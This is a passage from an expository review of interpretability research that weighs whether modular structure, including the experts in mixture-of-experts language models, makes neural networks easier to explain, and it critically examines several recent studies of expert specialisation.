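A tenfold reduction is useful, but it still leaves 49,545 interactions, far too many for a person to follow. If one sentence could replace the 4,950 interactions inside each module, the explanation would need only ten sentences and 45 interfaces. The thermometer in each room can stand in for the room's details because heat evens out. Activity doesn't even out across the neurons in a module, and we can usually learn little from its average about what they compute. Weak interaction between modules is therefore not enough for the larger reduction, which also requires a short description that can replace each module's internal interactions.

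Simon also gave a reason to expect hierarchies in nature. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. One builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. The other makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only a few parts per call. With a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long. Evolution should likewise produce complex organisms much faster through stable intermediate forms.

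The philosopher Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, thinks the analogy between evolution and manufacture is too strict. Evolution often reuses an existing part for a new purpose, which leaves connections across levels, and some research on signalling inside cells suggests that everything in a cell communicates with everything else. The analogy is weaker still for neural networks. A network has all its parts from the start, training adjusts them together, and an interruption destroys nothing if the developers have saved a copy. Other pressures might produce modules in a network, but the watchmaker analogy is no reason to expect them.

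Simon left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that aren't. Interpretability researchers have the same problem, since the modules they find may just be the parts that were easiest to find.

### Four premises

To conclude that a modular network is easier to explain, we need all of the following:

1. Little passes between the modules.
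2. Each module does one kind of thing.
3. That thing has a short description.
4. People can work out what the whole network does from the descriptions of its modules.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

A network is easier to explain when little passes between its modules. This is hard to guarantee in a transformer because all its parts share the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. The K2 Team's 32B model has 64 layers of 64 attention heads, which makes about 8.3 million pairs in which the later head can read what the earlier one wrote. Even if every head had one simple job, ablating one could change the input to every head in later layers.

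Heads don't have to use all these connections. Each reads and writes only a small part of the stream, so two heads can use separate directions and have no effect on each other. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that two language models pass information between layers through such narrow channels. One channel in GPT-2 has three dimensions, while the whole stream has at least 768. Simon found a similar case in economics, where consumption has strong links to most industries, and he loosened his definition to allow it. We could likewise treat the residual stream as a shared channel outside the modules. Researchers would then have to measure how much each module reads from the stream, because the wiring diagram doesn't show it.

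A module is easier to explain if it does one kind of thing, but even a well-isolated module can have several unrelated jobs, such as matching brackets and correcting spelling. Each job may be easy to describe, but a researcher who tests the module only on code will miss the spelling correction. Superposition can lead a network to use the same parts for unrelated jobs.

A module can have a single job and still need a long description. A module that only worked out the grammatical gender of German nouns would need little from the rest of the network. But although some noun endings follow rules, many nouns don't, so a full description would include a list of thousands of words. Simon made a related point with a grid of 64 letters that he could describe in 35 symbols because the same blocks kept recurring. Without that repetition, dividing the grid into blocks would not have shortened the description.

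**People can work out what the whole does.** Chirimuuta quotes the philosopher John Haugeland on the parts of a radio. The tuner, preamplifier and power amplifier each have a few well-defined inputs and outputs, so an engineer can explain the radio in terms of these three components. An arbitrary group of connected resistors and capacitors isn't a component in this sense, even though an engineer understands each resistor. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gesell and De Brigard, 2018) argues that breaking a person's abilities down into simpler functions may give a different hierarchy from building up from neurons.

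Mixture-of-experts models add a problem of numbers. A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, has this many possible selections:

128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.4 trillion

A computer checking a million selections of experts per second would need more than two weeks to go through the 1.4 trillion possible in one layer, and about 65 billion years for every combination across two layers. This would be unnecessary if the experts' effects simply added up, because 128 descriptions and an account of the router would then cover every case. The experts' outputs do add up within one layer, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so two experts together can affect the answer in a way that neither does alone. How many of the selections need separate treatment is therefore an empirical question.

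Errors can also accumulate, so good descriptions of all the modules don't guarantee a good explanation of the model. Each token passes through 366 routed experts in DeepSeek's Pro model. Suppose our description of each expert were right 99% of the time, errors were independent, and any single error ruined the prediction. We would then predict the model's output correctly only 0.99³⁶⁶ of the time, or about 2.5%. That estimate is much too pessimistic, because many small errors don't change the answer.

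### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Even when all four premises are true, researchers have to find the modules and describe them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could do this for a machine that engineers understand completely.

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The chip is modular and hierarchical. Registers store numbers, a decoder interprets instructions, and an arithmetic unit does sums. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. An earlier project had photographed the chip and simulated its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run games, so Jonas and Kording could record and alter every part of the simulated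 chip. They treated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three "behaviours" to study.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a state | There is only one physical type |
| Break each transistor in turn | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped just one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
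| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | Those examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products |
| Use one region's past to predict another's activity | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed for Pitfall |
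| Reduce all the activity to six components | Matches with the clock and with the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little of the computation |

None of these methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions that students learn in an introductory course.

The result from breaking transistors bears most directly on language models, because ablation works the same way. If breaking a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, and those games are the controls, the transistor scores perfectly on both necessity and specificity under the formulas of Barez and colleagues. But it does something much simpler than run Donkey Kong, perhaps as part of an adder, so calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would be an easy mistake. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. Jonas and Kording think the test would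 have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, since they could then have looked for one.

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison with the brain was unfair. Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). He pointed out that a chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware", and that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. His objection has some force for language models too. The instructions for Donkey Kong are on a game cartridge, so there was little reason to expect any of the chip's transistors to be specific to that game. But training shapes a language model's weights directly, and some of its parts may well be specific to a subject.

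Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, accept the result but blame the way the study used behaviour. Nobody was playing the games, and the experiments didn't test any hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first note how objects in the game move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, then look for the parts of the chip responsible for each.

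Interpretability researchers can follow this advice more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can give a model any prompt, including one that isolates a single operation, and repeat the run exactly. But they don't have a textbook that lists the operations to look for. The chip shows that a machine can have clear modules with short descriptions even when a whole set of respectable methods fails to find them.

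### Studying the messages between modules

Another approach is to start with what passes between the modules. For example, a waiter in a restaurant might write orders on slips of paper for the cook. A given mark has to mean the same thing every day, or the cook will make the wrong dish. If there are so many possible orders that numbering each one is impractical, the slip needs separate fields for the table, the dish and anything to leave out. Someone who learned this format could read any order, even a combination no customer had asked for before.

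Proponents of this approach expect something similar inside neural networks. Modules that work together need signals with stable meanings, and a module that develops later can more easily use an existing format than establish a new one. Researchers who learned one format could read everything encoded in it, which should take less work than studying features one by one. Editing the network might also be safer, because changing a message should affect only the parts that read it. *Talking Heads* gives this some support, since it found the same mechanism for passing information in many tasks that involve retrieving something from the prompt.

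Critics doubt that working systems need clear boundaries. They point to a function in MySQL, a widely used database program, that runs for almost every search. The function has over 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables, because for about twenty years the easiest way to improve it was often to reuse an existing variable. Training might have the same effect on a network, since a neuron can learn to use any helpful signal it can read from the residual stream. But one tangled function doesn't make the whole program tangled, because the rest of MySQL still calls it with a fixed set of inputs.

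Another worry is that a model might store many procedures in memory and use general-purpose parts to carry them out, as the 6502 microprocessor does. Anyone who knows the format can read every number that the 6502's parts exchange, but they can't tell which is the player's score and which is the position of a barrel, because that depends on the program. The approach is most promising where a channel always carries the same kind of content, and researchers have to establish this for each channel.

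### A modular architecture doesn't guarantee specialised modules

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the case for building AI systems from modules. In a typical modular system, according to Salatiello, the modules are specialised, interact sparsely and work largely on their own. The benefits the review lists for AI are mostly about learning, such as acquiring new skills without losing old ones, and ease of explanation isn't among them. The review also gives a formal definition:

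f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

The modules m₁ to m_M each process the input x, and φ combines their outputs. A mixture-of-experts layer fits this formula whether or not its experts specialise, because the formula describes only the architecture.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They made up tasks with known rules. In the simplest kind, the network receives two numbers and a label for which rule to apply, and each rule is a different weighted sum. If rule 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ − 3x₂, then for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 the correct answer is 4 under rule 1 and −5 under rule 2. The modular networks had as many modules as rules, so each module could in principle handle one rule.

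They compared four designs:

| Design | What determines each module's contribution |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is one large network |
| Modular | Learned scores based on the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | Learned scores based on the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks of various sizes on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. GT-Modular, the design with perfect specialisation, usually performed best, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular design generally beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic design sometimes did better. The modular networks didn't learn to use one module per rule, even though they could have and it would have reduced their errors. Basing the modules' scores on the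 rule label alone helped somewhat, but the modules still didn't fully specialise.

The networks failed in two ways, and both got worse as the number of rules increased. One was *collapse*, in which some modules do little or nothing while others handle several rules. The other was poor specialisation, in which several modules share the work on the same rule. Mittal and colleagues measured the two failures separately, and a small example shows why. Say there are four equally common rules and four modules.

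| How the modules divide the work | Collapse (0 is best) | Lack of specialisation (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| Two modules take one rule each, one takes two, and one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The collapse score here is 1 − 4 × (the share of the work done by the least-used module). The other score is 1 minus the information that the choice of module gives about the rule, as a fraction of the maximum. In the last row, the work is perfectly balanced, but the choice of module gives no information about the rule. Developers of mixture-of-experts models balance the load between experts. This helps to prevent collapse, and Mittal and colleagues suggest it might also help experts specialise, but a balanced layer can still have experts with no distinct function.

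These were small networks on artificial tasks, and all their modules could contribute to every answer, whereas a language model's router runs only a few experts. The study measured accuracy and specialisation, not how well people understood the networks. Its main advantage was that the researchers knew the rules and could build the perfectly specialised network for comparison. Nobody has such rules for language, so researchers studying a real model's experts have to work out what the specialties might be and whether the experts have them.

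## Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model have functions people can name?

For years there were two main guesses about what the experts in a language model do. Either they specialise in subjects, such as biology or programming, or they process particular kinds of token, such as verbs or punctuation, whatever the subject.

Developers have reported conflicting results on whether experts specialize by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) write in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the technical reports on several open models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, show that text from different domains activates markedly different experts. In 2024, Mixtral's developers compared routing on parts of the Pile, a large text collection that separates research papers, code and other sources, and wrote that "we do not observe obvious patterns" by topic. OpenMoE's developers concluded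 that routing depends mostly on the token itself and hardly on its context.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts look alike because they started as copies of one dense layer, and that OpenMoE needed more training. They also found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts whether the text was about daily life or code. The overlap shrank in later layers.

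The remaining difficulty is measuring specialisation on real text. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that experts specialise on artificial data with well-defined clusters, but real text has no agreed clusters to check them against.

Herbst and colleagues argue that both older views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics). Their argument starts with the neurons inside the experts.

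### Cleaner neurons inside experts

We might expect less superposition in an MoE model because each expert may have fewer features to store. In the earlier example, chess moves, Welsh place names and chemical formulas had to share two dimensions. Suppose a router sends chemical formulas to one expert and everything else to another, and each expert has two dimensions. The first expert then stores one feature and the second stores two, so every feature can have its own neuron.

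In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied toy models and found that they were more monosemantic when a smaller share of their experts ran. They propose defining an expert's specialisation by the features it represents cleanly, not by its share of the load. The experts in their models specialised in coherent combinations of features, but only when suitably initialised.

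Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six MoE and six dense language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX, elements of code and simple properties of text such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and tested it on held-out tokens. If a classifier using one neuron does as well as a classifier using 64, the concept probably isn't spread over many neurons.

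They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true examples found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the examples gets 0.18.

Single neurons in MoE experts often scored close to the maximum, while single neurons in dense models scored much lower. The gap narrowed as k, the number of neurons used, increased. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, scored clearly higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many per token. MoE models with sparser routing also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scored noticeably higher than Mixtral, which has less sparse routing.

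These comparisons favour the MoE models, because each score is the best result from any layer and, in an MoE model, from any expert. The numbers of candidates, worked out from the models' published dimensions, are very different:

| Model | Layers or experts tried per concept | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 352,256 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 3,670,016 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
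| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |

The best of 1,024 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 32 even if the underlying neurons are no better. The MoE scores are also noisier because each expert is tested only on the tokens its router sends it, which for OLMoE is about 625 of the 5,000 on average. Routing can also change the proportion of tokens that are examples of the concept. If nine tenths of the tokens that reach an expert are examples, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 simply because of which tokens the router selected.

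The number of neurons can't fully explain the trend with sparsity, since Mixtral has nearly as many neurons as Qwen3. But the number of experts tried also rises with sparsity in this table, so the data don't separate their effects. It would help to divide each dense layer into as many random groups as an MoE layer has experts, choose the best group on one set of tokens, and score it on another.

A neuron can also get a good single-neuron score without being monosemantic. The LaTeX examples came from research papers, so a neuron that responded to both subscripts and recipes could still score perfectly. Even with these reservations, it seems likely that sparse routing reduces superposition, since results from both the toy models and the language models support this, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

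### How to label an expert

Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to whole experts. They could have collected the tokens with the highest router weights, but an expert can have a high weight and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. They therefore scored each token x by the length of the vector that expert i actually adds:

score = gᵢ(x) × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

A router weight of 0.6 and an output of length 2 give a score of 1.2, while a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10 give a score of 3.

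They used the score as follows:

1. Run the model on two million tokens of the Pile, in snippets of 32 tokens, and give each snippet the score of its highest-scoring token.
2. Keep the top 40 snippets for each expert.
3. Show 20 of them to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the three tokens that the expert most strongly promotes at each peak. This model writes a label of 3 to 12 words.
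4. Give the label to a second copy of Gemini, with 10 of the remaining snippets and 10 from other experts in the same layer. It decides which ones fit, and its decisions get an F1 score.

They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3, the sparsest of the three models, often scored above 0.9.

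The best example is expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE. Its label, "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", scored a perfect 1.0. The expert writes most strongly on single-letter variables inside nested formulas, where it mostly promotes closing braces. The label is much closer to a functional definition than "mathematics" would be, because it includes an effect on the output.

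The labels fell into four rough groups:

| Role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological words after pieces such as "amine" |
| Syntactic | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Promotes likely continuations after words such as "and" |
| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes patent and legal vocabulary |
| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX brackets |

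(Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the last of OLMoE's 16 layers.) Some experts have very narrow specialties. One in OLMoE completes the terminology of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

Some labels failed because the label-writing model relied too heavily on a few striking snippets. It labeled one expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", based on words like "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert also promotes ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1.

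To support their claim that experts do narrow tasks, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert's promoted tokens differ from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert 17 scores 0.05 with 10 broad clusters and 0.35 with 5,000 fine ones. This pattern is common in late layers, and they take it as evidence that experts don't specialize in subjects. But some of the rise is automatic, because splitting clusters into smaller ones generally can't lower the score. The broad clusters also aren't subjects. Their example of one consists of word stems, so a biology expert might also score low with the broad clusters.

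### Does the expert cause what the label describes?

To test the labels causally, the researchers had Gemini write 20 new sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based on the expert's label, and checked them by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, whose score it should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then calculated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it usually wasn't selected at all.

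Ranking in the top eight means less than it seems to. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts in each layer and the other 56 contribute zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. The control result is also close to chance, since the labelled experts were idle on 80% of the control sentences and a randomly chosen expert would be idle on 87.5% of tokens.

The test still shows that when people write new text from a label, the router selects the labeled expert far more often than one time in eight. In the terms used earlier, the label passes a test of engagement on new inputs.

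The calculation doesn't show whether the model needs the expert to predict "room", because nobody removed the expert to check. It measures only how much an expert's output directly contributes to predicting one word, leaving out any effect through later layers. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend checking labels with ablations.

### One expert, many unrelated jobs

Even if every neuron in an expert were monosemantic, the expert might not be. It could have one neuron for spices and another for instructions to a C++ compiler. Herbst and colleagues expect the router to prevent this by sending each expert a coherent family of tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested that expectation in *RouterInterp* and found an expert whose label included both.

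They used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features, then estimated which features push the router towards each expert. They took the 20 most influential features for each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single theme, its features should all have landed in one cluster. Features scattered at random would have covered about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features covered 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

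A specialist in one subject, such as biology, could cover several of the 50 clusters, but eleven is a lot, and closer to random than to a single theme. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in unrelated collections of small topics, which they call superposed specialisation.

They suggest two reasons for this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as rare features can share neurons. Load balancing may also spread subjects across experts. If a training batch contains mostly legal text and the balancing rule requires tokens to be spread evenly, the router has to send legal tokens to every expert. In line with this, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a study in which balancing over small batches left a model with the same pattern of expert use on every topic.

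Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral developers' analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts received a disproportionately large share of their tokens from code or research papers. But for most pairs of an expert and a source, the source made up about the same share of the expert's tokens as of all the tokens.

They then tested how well different descriptions predict when the router selects an expert. Each test had 15 passages where the router selected the expert and 85 where it didn't.

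| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Look up the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made as Herbst and colleagues made them | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp*, using 45 features per expert | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The scores above 0.8 and below 0.4 come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. The original test had equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. Its positive snippets were also the ones where the expert had the largest effect. An average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the labelling run, and its label comes from 20 of the top 40 snippets. Such a label can accurately describe when the expert has the largest effect but be a poor guide to the other tokens it processes.

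The better descriptions from *RouterInterp* are also longer. Going from 25 features to 45 adds about 90 tokens of text and improves the score by only 0.03. At some point the description becomes a list that is too long to be much use as a name. It also covers only which tokens reach the expert. Finding out what the expert computes and what effect it has later would require separate tests.

### The standing committee

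In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a different argument against the idea that experts are specialists. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average router weights, taking as many experts as the model runs per token.

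The lists were almost the same in every domain. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78, and two random lists of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would typically score about 0.07. The average similarity was about 0.87 for each of the three models.

They then defined a layer's "standing committee" as the experts that are on the list in more than 80% of domains and have the best combinations of high and steady rank. Committees had between one and five members, and their share of the routing weight varied widely. The largest share was 70.5%, for four experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while OLMoE's committees received between 14.5% and 44%.

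The researchers recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question. If their prompts followed the usual MMLU format, every one ended with "Answer:", whatever the subject. At that point the model always has to produce a letter from A to D, so similar routing across subjects would not be surprising. The router might still have used quite different experts in the middle of the question.

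To check that the result didn't depend on MMLU, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with a large share of the weight. But most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they list, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 of them were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer, though that is more than chance would produce.

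The selection rule may exaggerate the turnover, because it can drop an expert that is still near the top. When OLMoE ran six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained. Still, the evidence is stronger for committees that are stable across subjects within one format than for committees that are stable across all text.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation for why committees form. A router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P to get the experts' scores, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Suppose every vector is the sum of a part μ that all tokens share and a part ξ that is particular to the token:

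Ph = Pμ + Pξ

If Pμ is (3, 0, 0, 0) for four experts, expert 1 starts so far ahead that it will run on nearly every token. If Pμ is (1, 1, 1, 1), the shared part raises all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. They prove, for a simplified model, that a load-balancing penalty pushes the router towards the second case, and they see signs of this in gpt-oss-20b. A committee would then reflect whatever the tokens in a dataset have in common, which fits the change in its membership between MMLU and web text.

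They also found that two unrelated prompts, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, used almost identical sets of experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. The overlap covered the whole prompt, not just the last token. The sets diverged once the model began to write its answer. Removing the chat template, the fixed text that frames a conversation, reduced the overlap. The researchers suspect that the later layers were already preparing the standard opening of a response.

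### What happens without the committee

In an ablation, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaled the other experts' weights, and reran the MMLU questions.

| Layer masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Masking so few experts does severe damage, but it is hard to tell what kind. With layer 26 masked, about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, whereas random guessing among four options would get 25%. This suggests that the model could no longer answer in the required way. We can't tell from the table whether it had also lost the ability to reason about the question.

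Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare masking the committee with masking other experts that carry a similar load. Masking any group that handles half of a layer's routing weight might do as much harm. Their data include candidates for this comparison. In one layer, an expert was on the list in all nine domains and had a fairly high average weight, but wasn't part of the committee.

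They also describe the committee as a controller for reasoning and syntax, because words such as "Suppose", "Which" and "the" repeatedly go to its members. That shows which tokens the experts receive, but an expert that receives "Suppose" might do something quite trivial with it.

### Can both findings be true?

The two studies' findings are mostly compatible. If two of the 64 experts in a layer form a committee, the other 62 might still have narrow jobs. The studies also measure different things, since a high router weight doesn't guarantee a large output. Wang, Xu and colleagues rank experts by router weight on exam questions, while Herbst and colleagues look for the tokens on which an expert's output is largest.

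One expert seems to appear in both studies. Wang, Xu and colleagues report a committee of experts 17, 52 and 60 in layer 16 of OLMoE, which together receive 44% of the routing weight. They number layers from 1, so their layer 16 is layer 15 in the other study, and their expert 17 should be the one that closes LaTeX brackets. It has a perfect label, yet it also gets a large weight at the end of questions about history and law. It may add very little there, or it may have a second function that its top 40 snippets didn't show. Measuring the length of its output vector on the MMLU questions would help to decide between these explanations.

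The two papers' conclusions conflict more than their data do. The label on expert 17 describes some of its work well, but it can't fully define the expert's function if the expert matters on those exam questions. Experts shared across subjects can still be specialised, because tasks such as closing brackets or producing an answer letter are specialties that don't depend on the subject.

A text's subject may not even be the main influence on routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that many models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three MoE models. Two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of their most-used experts. One model's solutions to two different questions overlapped at least as much.

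### Domain experts and driver experts

*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the word "specialist" tends to cover. A *domain expert* is one that the router prefers for a certain kind of task, and a *driver expert* is one whose routing score strongly affects the model's output. The paper studies Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on emotion recognition in dialogue, MMLU and school mathematics.

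To find domain experts, they multiplied how often an expert runs by how certain the router is when choosing it. A committee member would score high on every task, so only differences between tasks indicate a preference. To find drivers, they changed an expert's routing score by a fixed amount and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. Most of the active experts were generalists, which is consistent with the committee result.

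The researchers then multiplied the chosen experts' routing scores by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2. Lowering the drivers' scores reduced mathematics accuracy from 80% to 75% for Mixtral and from 85% to 76% for DeepSeek-MoE. On MMLU, no change altered accuracy by much more than two percentage points. Raising the scores increased accuracy slightly, by an average of 2.08% for domain experts and 3.00% for drivers.

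The tables compare these results with the unmodified models and with a retrained router, but not with equal changes to other experts. It is also unclear why, in mathematics, raising the domain experts and raising the drivers gave identical accuracy to four decimal places in all three models, when lowering the two groups gave different results.

Tokens linked to domain experts include "treaty" and "hypertension", while those linked to drivers include "how" and "because". Drivers are identified by their influence, which doesn't show what they compute, so these tokens don't establish that drivers handle reasoning.

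### Finding the experts a fact depends on

The best-controlled ablations so far concern single facts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) use the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in some languages but not in others. They ask the model, for example, which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). If certain experts get more weight in the languages where the model answers correctly, those experts may help retrieve the fact.

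The researchers asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B several hundred questions in 12 to 42 languages each. They left out the first and last few layers, which mostly handle language itself, and about 5% of experts that were prominent on many questions. They subtracted each expert's average weight in each language, then used a statistical test to find experts with higher weights when the model answered correctly. This gave at most 25 experts per question out of roughly 6,000. For each question, they then switched off all of these experts together and asked the question again.

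| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is the control that the committee study lacks. Switching off the experts that matter for one fact has almost no effect on another, so they can't simply be experts for answering questions. But the experts were selected and tested on the same questions in the same languages. A stronger test would find the experts in half the languages and switch them off in the other half.

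The method applies only to facts that a model gets right in some languages and wrong in others. Among these, switching off the experts worked less well when the model was right in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because it could retrieve better-known facts in several ways. For GLM-4.5-Air, switching them off removed the correct answer in every language for 69 of 381 questions.

This result shows that experts have a causal role, but it doesn't identify their functions. Most of the experts found for a question were unique to that question, and they were spread across many layers. Bandarkar and colleagues can't tell whether an expert stores the fact or performs some step in retrieving it. Raising the experts' router scores didn't help the model answer in the languages where it had failed. Researchers can test the claim that an expert is one of about 20 that GLM-4.5-Air needs for *Homo habilis*,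 but that claim doesn't describe what the expert computes.

### Why methods for dense models transfer poorly

Bandarkar and colleagues report that many methods for locating functions in dense models, including circuit analysis, are hard to adapt to MoE models. They attribute this to the router's all-or-nothing choices and to how MoE models spread information over many redundant parts.

All-or-nothing choices cause problems for methods that estimate a part's importance from the effect of a very small change. In the four-expert example from the start, the router scores were 2.0, 0.1, 1.2 and −0.5, so experts 1 and 3 ran. A small increase in expert 2's score has no effect, so such a method would give expert 2 an importance of zero. But if the score rises above 1.2, expert 2 replaces expert 3 and the output may change substantially.

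Ablation has a related problem, because removing one expert also affects others. If a researcher switches off expert 3 by giving it the lowest score, expert 2 runs in its place, and expert 1's weight rises from 0.69 to 0.87. Any of these changes also alters the vector that later layers receive, so their routers may choose different experts too. In a dense model, later parts also receive a different input after an ablation, but the same parts still run.

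Patching has the same problem. When a researcher inserts activity from a prompt about Italy into a run on a prompt about France, the answer may change because of the information in that activity or because later routers select different experts. Holding the routers' selections fixed would separate the two effects, but it would put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

Redundancy makes a negative result hard to interpret. In the experiments on facts, switching off experts sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. This happened in 3% to 4% of cases, even when the experts were chosen at random, compared with about 2% when the researchers ran the same question again without switching any off. Bandarkar and colleagues think the models were reaching the answer by a different route. A model could also use a different route to keep giving a correct answer after an expert is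 switched off, which would hide that expert's importance.

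## Does a designed hierarchy fix what each level does?

In a mixture-of-experts model, training determines what each expert does. The designers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) instead chose each part's job in advance, assigning planning to the slow part and details to the fast one. If a design could determine what each part does, HRM should be unusually easy to explain.

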